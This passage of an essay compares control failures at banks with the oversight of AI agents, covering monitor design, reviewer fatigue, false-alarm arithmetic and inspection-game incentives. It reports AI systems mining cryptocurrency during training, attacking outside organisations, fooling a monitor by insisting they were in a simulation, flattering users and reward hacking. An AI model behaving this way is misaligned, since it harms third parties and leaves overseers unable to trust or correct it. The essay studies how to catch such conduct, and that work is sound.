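That omission is one of several reasons to be cautious about the story. The description is only a few paragraphs long and gives no dates, number of mining episodes or log excerpts. It also doesn't explain where the proceeds would have gone, although mining earns nothing without an account to receive the money. The agent might have run someone else's mining software without choosing to mine, which would make the episode more like an ordinary malware infection.

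The team says such behavior emerged as a side effect of reinforcement learning. But it does not show that mining ever earned the agent a higher score, so the reason for the behavior remains uncertain. The timing and the logs are reasonably good evidence that the agent was involved, if the team read them correctly, but outsiders cannot check this without the records.

The paper describes ROCK, the team's system for running agents in isolated environments, as restricting each environment's network access. Either those restrictions were not yet in place or they failed to stop the agent, and the team does not say which.

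### Accurate records with no reader

Anthropic's and Alibaba's staff did not have to deal with false records, unlike the control staff at Barings and Société Générale. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, and Alibaba's training logs contained the commands behind the suspicious traffic. Both companies could have learned what had happened without a confession or an outside document.

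However, the people with the records had no particular reason to search them for an attack. A team running a hacking test wants to know whether the model succeeded, and a team training a programming agent wants to know whether it is improving. Both can tell from the scores. Dividing the work between Anthropic and Irregular did not provide the check that segregation of duties is meant to provide, because each could assume the other had made sure the environment was closed.

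An accurate log of actions can also come with a misleading explanation. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reads an agent's reasoning and actions after the fact, would have caught the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as causing no real harm. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent.

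Control staff at Société Générale made the same mistake when they let Kerviel explain his own trades, except that Mythos 5 was not answering anyone's questions. Removing the reasoning is not a complete solution either, since the monitor caught the research model's attack mainly because that model's reasoning described the harm. It would be safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ.

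Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a test or training run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In Anthropic's tests, the monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents.

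## Attention failures: rare events, too many alerts and partial views

When a monitor raises an alert, a person usually has to judge it, and even conscientious people are bad at some kinds of checking. They overlook things that seldom occur, check a machine less carefully when it is usually right, and fail to recognize a problem when each of them sees only a small part of it. Psychologists have run many experiments on rare events and on trust in machines, but the evidence on scattered information comes mostly from cases like those at Société Générale and OpenAI.

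### Why people miss what they rarely see

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search crowded images, somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners examine. When half of the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test by asking volunteers to find a tool among pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 10 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 31 percent when one in fifty did.

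Fleck and Mitroff also gave half of their 20 volunteers a key for taking back their previous answer. This group missed only 10 percent of the rare tools. They had apparently noticed many of the tools just after pressing "no", which had become automatic after a long run of "no" answers. Letting people take back a decision is a simple remedy, but it may not help much in slower work. The volunteers took less than three seconds per image on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

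In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists at a city hospital over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that cancer stayed rare, rising only from about 0.3 to 1 percent of patients. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing that it was an experiment, they missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during routine work.

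The hospital and the experiment differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the most obvious alternative explanation, that people try harder when real patients depend on them, would have produced the opposite result. For anyone who runs a control department, this comparison is better evidence than the student experiments because it concerns experts who had plenty of time and a strong reason to be careful.

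Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before saying "yes", but their ability to tell a target from a harmless item did not change consistently. The average effect may be exaggerated because effects tended to be larger in smaller studies, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

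The effect was also stronger when experimenters told people after each answer whether it was right. With rare targets, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Staff at Société Générale may have learned the same lesson each time Kerviel cancelled a trade and the discrepancy went away.

Another explanation for why people miss rare targets is that their attention wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The cause matters because breaks might help a tired reviewer but would do less for one who has stopped expecting to find anything.

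Most experiments use targets that appear in a few percent of images, while many control staff never encounter a rogue trader. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

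One remedy is to plant targets and tell people afterward whether they found them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this reduced misses in the laboratory, but people improved mainly at finding the kind of target the experimenters had planted. If a bank planted fake trades with missing counterparties, its staff would probably get better at noticing missing counterparties, but not necessarily at catching a rogue trader who used a different method.

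### Checking a machine that usually works

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its errors warrant. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, finds that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Focusing on the manual work is sensible while the automated system works, but a person who has stopped checking the system has no way of knowing when it fails.

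Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* using an AI coding agent. They gave 36 people who knew some Python six tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

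The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with recorded results. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor would therefore have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure. Time was a better clue, because they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

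A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed the hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it came in the next task, but only once out of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These groups are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, such a drop would explain why an organization that has just had a scare can relax again after a few uneventful weeks.

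After the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had really performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, compared with 17 percent for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Experts who form their own opinion first may be harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples before and after seeing an AI system's advice. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, and corrected a mistake after right advice in 29. The 7 percent understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the advice was presumably right in many of the 560 assessments. Even so, asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a simple precaution.

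### Evidence that never adds up

An organization can also miss a problem when everyone pays attention. Suppose one trader in 1,000 is hiding something, and three departments each notice a different oddity: unusual cash needs, cancelled trades and surprisingly high profits. Each oddity is ten times as common among dishonest traders as among honest ones.

A department that sees only its own oddity should multiply the odds of dishonesty by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999. The chance of dishonesty is still only about 1 percent, so it is reasonable to accept a plausible explanation. Someone who sees all three oddities should multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, which makes them 1,000:999, or about even. At those odds, nobody should take the trader's word. The bank can therefore miss the fraud even if each department judges its own evidence correctly.

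Multiplying like this assumes that the oddities are unrelated among honest traders. But a very busy honest trader might well show all three, so the combined evidence would be weaker than in the example, though still much stronger than any one department's share. Dixon's accounting firm had several such pieces of evidence within one company and never put them together.

Meghan Leaver worked at a commodity trading company before studying its errors for her doctorate. In *Human Factors in Financial Trading* (2017), she recalls that information about an incident was often spread across several teams and locations, and that when the risk teams tried to make sense of it, people held different and changing views of what was happening. A shared database would help gather the facts, but it would not settle such disagreements. Someone has to be responsible for asking whether the different explanations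 can all be true.

It would also help to file alerts by trader or AI agent instead of by type of discrepancy, so that whoever reviews the fourth query about the same one also sees the first three. This would help less with busy traders, who would have long files for innocent reasons. There are few good experiments on scattered warnings in real companies, so the case that scattering makes problems easier to miss rests mainly on reasoning and on examples of organizations that failed.

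### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare enough. Anthropic's review in July 2026 found six bad runs among 141,006. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It would most likely catch all six, but it would also flag many of the 141,000 harmless runs:

0.01 × 141,000 = 1,410 false alarms

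6 / (6 + 1,410) = 1/236

So only one alert in 236 would be real. At 15 minutes per alert, one person would need almost nine weeks to check them all. That is a modest amount of work to discover that a company's AI models have attacked three organizations. It would be harder to stay careful through the 1,410 false alerts. Real cases would make up about 0.4 percent of the alerts, close to the normal share of cancers in the breast screening study. If the reviewer missed 30 percent of them, as the radiologists did, they would catch only about four of the six.

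Catching a larger share of the bad runs would hardly change this result. Almost everything depends on how often the monitor flags harmless ones:

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real, if all six are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 1 in 236 |
| 0.1% | 141 | About 1 in 25 |
| 0.04% | 56 | About 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | 14 | About 1 in 3 |

For one alert in ten to be real, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to be about 26 times lower than in the example. Adding a second check is an easier way to reach that proportion. If another monitor with the same accuracy examined the 1,416 flagged runs and made its mistakes independently, about 14 false alarms would remain. In practice, both monitors would make many of the same mistakes, because the logs of a harmless hacking test look like an attack to almost any reader.

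An organization can sometimes avoid the problem by looking for something more common than the harm. For example, checking for the open internet connection behind Anthropic's incidents would have produced very few false alarms.

### Warnings that came to nothing

A reader could object that the warnings in all these cases, from Barings to Meta, stand out only because something went wrong. The 97 emails at Knight Capital and the 75 alerts at Société Générale are easy to interpret in hindsight.

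In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events with several possible outcomes and told some of them which outcome had occurred. Those people overestimated how much they would have known without being told. This hindsight bias can lead investigators to blame staff for failing to foresee something that was not foreseeable.

Hindsight bias is well known, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replication studies, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's study. One with 890 participants succeeded in 2021, and two failed, one of them in 2025. However, *Complexity in simulation-based education* reports that psychologists consider the bias robust, and cites a review that found over 800 articles on it.

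Part of the disagreement may come from treating several effects as one. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people who learned an outcome rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand, the opposite of the usual claim. But their memories of their earlier expectations shifted toward what had happened. So inquiries should be especially wary of witnesses who say they had a bad feeling at the time but didn't write it down.

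Perrow's more serious point is that accident investigations examine only failures, a problem that would affect even an unbiased investigator. Leaver and Reader (2017), in *Safety Culture in Financial Trading*, examined ten British trading scandals and found weaknesses in the firms' safety culture in all of them. They reasonably conclude that blaming individual rule breakers is too simple. But they did not compare these firms with ones that had avoided scandal, so their study can't show whether those firms had better safety cultures.

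Kerviel's 75 alerts at Société Générale should be compared with the number produced by other traders with a similar volume of business over the same 20 months or so. His total meant little if they typically had 60, but it should have prompted an investigation well before 2008 if they typically had six. The comparison should also cover what happened after the alerts, such as how often honest traders cancelled a trade when someone asked about it. The bank had the records to make these comparisons, but its inspectors' reports don't include the figures.

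At the company Leaver studied, about 1 percent of trades contained a mistake, and people caught 96 percent of the mistakes before they caused harm. If a desk there made 5,000 trades a day, staff would deal with about 50 errors and stop 48 of them. Employees who assumed that the next discrepancy was also an honest mistake would nearly always be right. A large bank could be quite different from this one medium-sized firm, but the figures make the control staff's assumption easier to understand.

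Including the harmless cases does not always excuse the people involved. The danger of cold weather became much clearer when the commission on the *Challenger* disaster included the flights without damage. The warning in Kerviel's alerts could also become clearer if someone counted other traders' alerts.

AI companies can make this comparison more easily than banks could, because they can store transcripts of every harmless run. They could test a new monitor on past incidents and on a large random sample of ordinary runs, then publish the share of incidents it caught and the share of ordinary runs it flagged.

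### People and AI as reviewers of AI agents

People who supervise AI agents face the same limits of attention, and the volume of the agents' work makes the problem worse. At ten minutes each, one person would need nearly 12 working years to read Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Users are also trying to get a job done with the agent, which leaves even less attention for supervising it.

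Many companies nevertheless rely on users to approve an agent's actions one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". When Anthropic replaced most approval requests in Claude Code with an automated check, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users had been approving 97 percent of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped them altogether.

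A 97 percent approval rate would be right if 97 percent of the requests were harmless, so it does not prove that anyone was careless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read more carefully when they have a real choice to make. But plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

Anthropic's experiment is more convincing. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Part of the drop may be because hasty testers got through more requests, but it is what the research on rare targets would predict.

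The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. The clearest advantage of AI reviewers is that they can examine every action and transcript without necessarily becoming less accurate as they review more.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was announcing a product change. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many bad commands, they would catch only about 41 percent. The announcement also doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked, so nobody can work out what share of its alerts are real.

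Judging by Anthropic's numbers, having a person review every command as well as an AI system would probably add little. The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. That is 5 percent, compared with the 13.6 percent they caught overall, so the commands that got past the AI tended to get past people too. Using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

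AI reviewers also make mistakes. Language models used as judges tend to prefer their own output, which is a reason to be cautious about letting a model judge an agent built on the same model. A reviewer can also accept what an agent writes about itself, as Anthropic's monitor did when Mythos 5 kept repeating that it was in a simulation. Thousands of copies of one AI reviewer are likely to miss the same problems, whereas people get tired at different times and notice different things.

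Using a different company's model as the reviewer should reduce these problems, though models trained in similar ways may still share some weaknesses. Outside testing also helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work to see which ones Anthropic's check would miss. After Anthropic improved the check, the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the miss rate in normal use could be lower.

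Handing routine approvals to software makes the remaining human job harder because people get less practice at stepping in. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, warn that operators get less of this practice as a system does more by itself. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and deliberately slowing down important decisions. There is still little evidence that working with agents erodes people's skills over years, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing hidden defects than other people.

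The evidence for short-term inattention is much stronger, and it supports asking people fewer questions. An automated check can handle routine commands, while people decide on plans and irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Companies should also occasionally plant dangerous requests among the real ones, as the researchers did with the mammograms, because otherwise they will not know how many their reviewers miss.

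## Incentive failures: when those who should check gain from not checking

The radiologists who overlooked rare cancers wanted to find them. But at a bank or an AI company, the people who could find a problem are sometimes better off if nobody does, because the activity they would have to question brings in money, users or results.

### Why a firm might tolerate rogue traders

Rogue trading persists despite many laws and expensive compliance programs meant to stop it. In *Accounting for Greed*, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec (2000) argues that this is partly because managers have made "a conscious decision to tolerate some evasion" of their own limits. In her account, successful traders are greedy, independent and comfortable with risk. Firms recruit such people and pay them in ways that strengthen these traits, which also lead some of them to break the rules. A firm could watch every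 trade, but only by paying for software and supervisors and changing the culture that makes its traders profitable. Managers therefore accept an occasional disaster as a cost of doing business.

Krawiec argues that nobody rewards the firm that tightens its controls first. Outsiders can't tell good controls from bad ones until a large loss becomes public, and customers may care more about making money. After Salomon Brothers admitted entering false orders in customers' names, most of its customers kept trading government bonds through the firm. Most commentators at the time held the simpler view that rogue trading losses come from faulty controls. On that view, a bank that reads about Barings will separate trading from settlement to avoid going bankrupt too.

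Krawiec's argument is stronger for broken risk limits than for hidden losses. A trader who exceeds a limit and wins makes money for his manager and the shareholders too, which is why a UBS supervisor could congratulate Adoboli's desk on a profit made by exceeding one. A hidden loss benefits almost nobody but the trader. To explain why managers also overlook hidden losses, Krawiec turns to psychology. In Barry Staw's experiments, people gave more money to a failing company division if they had originally chosen to fund it. Other studies found that people rated an employee's work more highly if they had hired that employee. Barings' managers had promoted Leeson, so doubting him would have meant first doubting their own judgment.

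People who earn no bonus can also gain from not checking. Robert Citron, the treasurer of Orange County, California, lost about $1.5 billion of public money in 1994 on risky investments. State law required him to file monthly reports, but the county's board of supervisors never asked for them. The county regularly audited its other departments, but it had audited Citron only once in the previous four years. His high returns had let the county avoid choosing between raising taxes and cutting services. The accountant John Moorlach ran against him that year and criticized the investments, but voters reelected Citron by a landslide.

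A firm's response to a warning helps show whether the whole problem is faulty controls or whether managers gain from rogue trading. We would expect real repairs in the first case and repairs mostly for show in the second. UBS doesn't fit either prediction very well. It paid for a new alert system and staff training, which a bank content to have rogue traders seems unlikely to do, yet nobody there asked why Adoboli's desk was suddenly earning so much more. The incentive probably makes people reluctant to question profits more often than it leads them to permit fraud deliberately.

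Krawiec also makes the stronger claim that managers choose this deliberately. Her main evidence is that rogue trading persists and that some managers' surprise has been implausible. But rogue trading would also persist if it were simply hard to prevent. She calls her ideas "very preliminary" and proposes that researchers test them.

### A bonus that ignores losses

Traders typically received 10 to 12 percent of their net profits as a bonus, according to Krawiec. A trader might lose his job for losing money, but also for being cautious and earning less than his colleagues. He therefore had much to gain from a large bet and little extra to lose.

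Suppose a trader receives 10 percent of any profit at the end of the year and nothing if he loses. His supervisor receives 2 percent on the same terms. The trader can make one of two bets:

| | Small, fair bet | Large, bad bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 50% | 40% |
| Amount won or lost | $1 million | $10 million |
| Bank's average result before bonuses | $0 | $2 million loss |
| Trader's average bonus | $50,000 | $400,000 |
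| Supervisor's average bonus | $10,000 | $80,000 |

The large bet is worse for the bank but eight times better for both employees. If the supervisor discovers and stops it, she gives up an average of $80,000. She may do so anyway, out of honesty or fear for her job, but the bank has given her a financial reason to ignore it.

Making employees share losses can deter bad bets, but a bank can't collect more than they have. If the trader had to pay 10 percent of any loss, he would lose an average of $200,000 on the large bet and would refuse it. But suppose the bank can take only the $500,000 it has held back from his earlier bonuses. He then has a 40 percent chance of gaining $1 million and a 60 percent chance of losing $500,000, so the bet is still worth an average of $100,000 to him. The threat weakens as the bets grow, since a trader with nothing left to forfeit has no further reason to stop.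 Kerviel asked for a bonus of €600,000 for a year in which his hidden position passed €30 billion.

Banks have also found it hard to keep stricter pay plans when their competitors don't have them. After large trading losses in 1994, Salomon Brothers began paying employees up to half their income in company shares, which they couldn't sell for five years. Krawiec reports that the firm then lost 20 of its 200 managing directors, including several top traders, and later dropped the plan.

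### JPMorgan in 2012: the limit stayed and the ruler changed

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades its own staff had flagged for months. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) traces the loss to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so big that other traders called one of the London team, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

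The portfolio was supposed to protect the bank against losses elsewhere. Its net face value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. It lost $719 million in the first three months of 2012, according to the bank's figures at the time.

Between January 1 and April 30, the investment office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. Traders, risk staff and managers routinely received reports of these breaches, but mostly ignored them or raised the limit. Unlike Kerviel, the London traders did not enter fictitious trades to make a risk figure look small, so anyone who received the reports could see that the portfolio was over its limits.

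One of the limits was on value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on 19 days out of 20. In January the portfolio pushed the whole bank over this limit for four days, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase. At the end of the month, the bank let the investment office switch to a new value-at-risk model. The switch cut the office's measured risk by about half overnight and ended the breach, although the traders had not sold anything.

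The office's own limit was $95 million. Under the new model, JPMorgan reported that its value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May the bank went back to the old model, and the figure for the same quarter became $129 million. Measured the new way, a limit of $95 million allowed about as much risk as a limit of $183 million would have allowed before:

95 × 129 / 67 ≈ 183

A senior manager would have had to defend raising the limit to $183 million, nearly double its existing level. Changing the model had the same effect but looked like a technical improvement.

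An analyst in the investment office designed the new model, and the office pressed for its approval while over the limit. The office had a reasonable argument for the change, because its staff believed the old model exaggerated the risk, and a separate review group at the bank approved the new one. The bank later found that the model depended on figures that staff copied by hand between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look steadier than they were.

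The office's response to another model helps test whether staff simply wanted greater accuracy. Early in 2012, a separate calculation, which the bank used to work out how much capital it needed, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk officer in the investment office dismissed the result as "garbage". The figure was very close to the actual loss, though partly by luck, since such a model estimates a bad outcome rather than the most likely one. Within a few weeks, the office had adopted a model that halved its estimate of its own risk and rejected one that produced an alarming figure. Staff may have sincerely believed both judgments, because people tend to examine unwelcome numbers more severely than welcome ones.

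The traders concealed part of the losses by overvaluing their positions, and the bank later reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. That helps explain why managers underestimated the losses, but not why they tolerated the breaches. Reducing the portfolio in January would have meant selling at a loss and admitting that the strategy had failed. Afterward JPMorgan took back about two years' pay from the London employees it held most responsible, which was a serious penalty for them but a tiny fraction of the $6.2 billion loss.

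### GPT-4o in April 2025

While JPMorgan was misled by numbers about risk, OpenAI in April 2025 gave encouraging numbers about a new version of ChatGPT more weight than the doubts of people who had used it. The new version, an update to the GPT-4o model, was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

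A few days after withdrawing the update, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

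Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard test questions on the new version and compared the reactions of a small number of users trying it with those of people using the old one. Both results looked good. Experienced employees also spent time talking to the model, and some of them thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so nobody could measure what these testers had sensed. The company had to decide whether a few testers' bad impression was enough reason to hold back an update that users liked, and it chose to launch.

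OpenAI finished the launch on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the testers who were uneasy about the model. There is good reason to agree. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then judged it partly by whether users approved, so flattery would improve its score both times. That made the user trial a poor check for flattery, and the testers were the only people judging the model by a different standard. Still, OpenAI's decision to release the model was more reasonable than it looks now. Testers often dislike a change of style that most users would welcome, and a company that let any employee's unease stop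 a launch would release very little.

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers warned about the model. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team in charge of the model's tone called this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version, known internally as HH, had won the user trial because people came back to it more often. The Times also reported that ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, had made daily and weekly return rates the main measures of success.

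If the Times is right, the testers had identified the exact fault and OpenAI preferred the usage figures. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague, while the newspaper's account depends on what insiders chose to tell it. In both accounts, the company gave good numbers more weight than expert judgment.

Part of the explanation is that only some tests could stop a launch. OpenAI's safety tests could, but they dealt mostly with people trying to misuse the model. The company used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. It has since promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user figures look good. That promise will be hardest to keep when a popular update is ready and a competitor has just released its own.

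Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos 5. It released the version that its employees found more usable, even though that version scored slightly worse on alignment tests. At both companies, the benefit of going ahead was obvious and the evidence against it was weak enough to doubt.

### The inspection game

Economists and political scientists use a model called the inspection game to study how often someone needs to check. An employee can cheat or behave honestly, and an inspector can check or not. Honesty earns the employee nothing extra. Cheating earns a gain *g* if the inspector doesn't check. If the inspector does check, the employee who cheated loses the gain and suffers a penalty *F*, such as a fine or a prison sentence.

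Suppose the inspector checks with probability *q*. The average result of cheating is then

(1 − q) × g − q × F

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which happens when

q ≥ g / (g + F)

If the gain is $10,000 and the penalty is $90,000, the inspector needs to check one case in ten. The required share rises quickly as the penalty falls:

| Penalty compared with the gain | Share of cases the inspector must check |
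|---|---|
| 99 times as large | 1% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One-quarter as large | 80% |
| No penalty | 100% |

Without a penalty, an employee caught cheating ends up in the same position as an honest one. Cheating is then profitable on average unless the organization checks every case.

These figures assume that a check always finds the cheating. If checks miss some of it, the inspector has to check more cases. The professional testers who worked with Claude Code refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. An inspector who caught cheating at that rate could check every case and still deter nobody unless the penalty were more than six times the gain.

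The inspector's choice of whether to check is the part of the model that bears most directly on banks. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which each check costs the inspector *k* and catching a cheat earns a reward *r*. If a share *x* of employees are cheating, a check earns *x* × *r* on average, so checking is worthwhile only if *x* is greater than *k*/*r*. When cheating is rarer than that, inspectors have no incentive to check, and cheating then becomes more attractive. The two sides are in balance when the share of cheats is exactly *k*/*r*.

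If a check takes $1,000 worth of an inspector's time and catching a cheat earns her $50,000 in pay and promotion, about 2 percent of employees will cheat. If her managers are annoyed to lose a profitable trader and the catch is worth only $2,000 to her, half of employees will cheat. If it is worth less than $1,000, she has no reason to check, however common cheating is. Risk staff who could have stopped a portfolio at JPMorgan may well have been in that position, since they would have faced an immediate argument with the traders and received little credit for preventing a loss.

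The penalty *F* does not appear in *k*/*r*, which leads to the odd conclusion in the title of Tsebelis (1990), *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. Harsher penalties make employees more cautious for a while, but inspectors then find less and check less often, until cheating returns to its old level.

Tsebelis's conclusion depends on his assumptions, as a simulation by Ishikawa and Fontanari shows. They modeled groups of limited size in which people copy whoever is doing better than they are. Severe penalties tended to eliminate crime, but so, surprisingly, did penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over when penalties were between those levels. When inspectors were very scarce, penalties stopped mattering, and the outcome depended on how common crime had been at the start. These results come from a particular rule for copying other people, so they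 are of little help in deciding what penalty a bank should choose.

One of those assumptions is that inspectors decide each time whether to check. An employer can avoid the problem by fixing the rate of checking in advance and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing. The two-week absence that the Federal Reserve recommends works this way because it happens every year, whether or not anyone is suspicious.

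### Penalties for an agent

An AI agent has no savings to forfeit and can't go to prison. If a monitor catches it cheating on a task and stops the run, the agent loses only what it would have gained by succeeding. In the inspection game, this means the penalty *F* is close to zero, so the company would have to check every run. This assumes that agents weigh gains and losses as the employees in the model do, which is uncertain. But an agent that doesn't weigh them at all would be even harder to deter.

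A company can retrain an agent, however. Reinforcement learning works through ratings, even if the model doesn't fear a low one. Cheating becomes more common if it scores better on average than honest work, and less common if it scores worse.

The formula for deterrence applies to training even if the model has no fears or wishes. Suppose an agent earns one point for cheating undetected and nothing for honestly failing an impossible task. The company checks one run in ten and gives a score of −9 if it finds cheating. Cheating then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, so training no longer favors it. A slightly larger penalty would make training discourage it. The company can make the penalty as large as it likes because it is only a number in a program, while a court is limited in how severely it can punish a trader.

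This calculation holds only if the check recognizes the cheating. If one method of cheating is easy to spot and another always escapes detection, the hidden method still earns one point every time, whatever the penalty. Training would then reduce the obvious method and strengthen the hidden one. Heavy penalties can also discourage legitimate work, because a checker will sometimes mistake an unusual solution for a dishonest one.

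The ratings may reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was supposed to make ChatGPT more helpful, and the training before the Hugging Face attack gave high rewards to some agents that cheated. Retraining corrects a fault only after someone has noticed it and found a way to score it.

Retraining also comes too late to prevent damage in the current run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and a better rating for their successors would not have protected Hugging Face. The prospect of a check did not deter the agents either, since they attacked mainly to learn how the grading worked. Traders sometimes study their employer's controls to learn how they are checked, but they usually hold back when they think they will be caught.

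When an agent has access to money or passwords, checking each important action before it takes effect is therefore safer than relying on consequences afterward. Having human inspectors do this would be far too expensive, but software can do it, though imperfectly.

### Incentives that carry over to the overseers

The people who supervise AI agents respond to incentives as other people do, so *k*/*r* applies to them directly. An employee who stops a test run causes a delay that colleagues notice the same day. If stopping it prevents a break-in, nobody will ever see the break-in and the employee may look overcautious, so the reward for catching a problem is small and uncertain. Little is publicly known about how AI companies pay or promote these employees, so it is hard to judge how strong the pressure against stopping a run is.

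Using an automated monitor removes only part of the problem. The monitor has no bonus at stake, but someone has to decide how suspicious an action must be before the monitor stops it, and that person's colleagues want fewer interruptions. A company could respond to many alerts by raising the threshold, much as JPMorgan responded to its breaches by changing the model. Sometimes this would be right, since most of the alerts may be false, but there is a danger that the decision will be made by the team whose work keeps being interrupted.

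A sensible rule would require someone outside that team to approve any change to a limit, test or threshold, after seeing the old and new versions run side by side for some time. At JPMorgan, managers would have seen risk estimates of both $129 million and $67 million for the same portfolio and would have had to explain the difference. Companies training AI models could keep some of their launch tests out of training, so that a model can't do well on them just by getting better at pleasing the people who score it.

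Companies can also change overseers' incentives. They could give staff credit for a well-founded decision to stop a run even if the alarm proves false, and judge them partly on whether they catch problems the company has planted. An AI agent may not have the fear of punishment that deters some traders, but a deadline can discourage the person watching the agent from checking, much as a bonus discouraged the person watching the trader.

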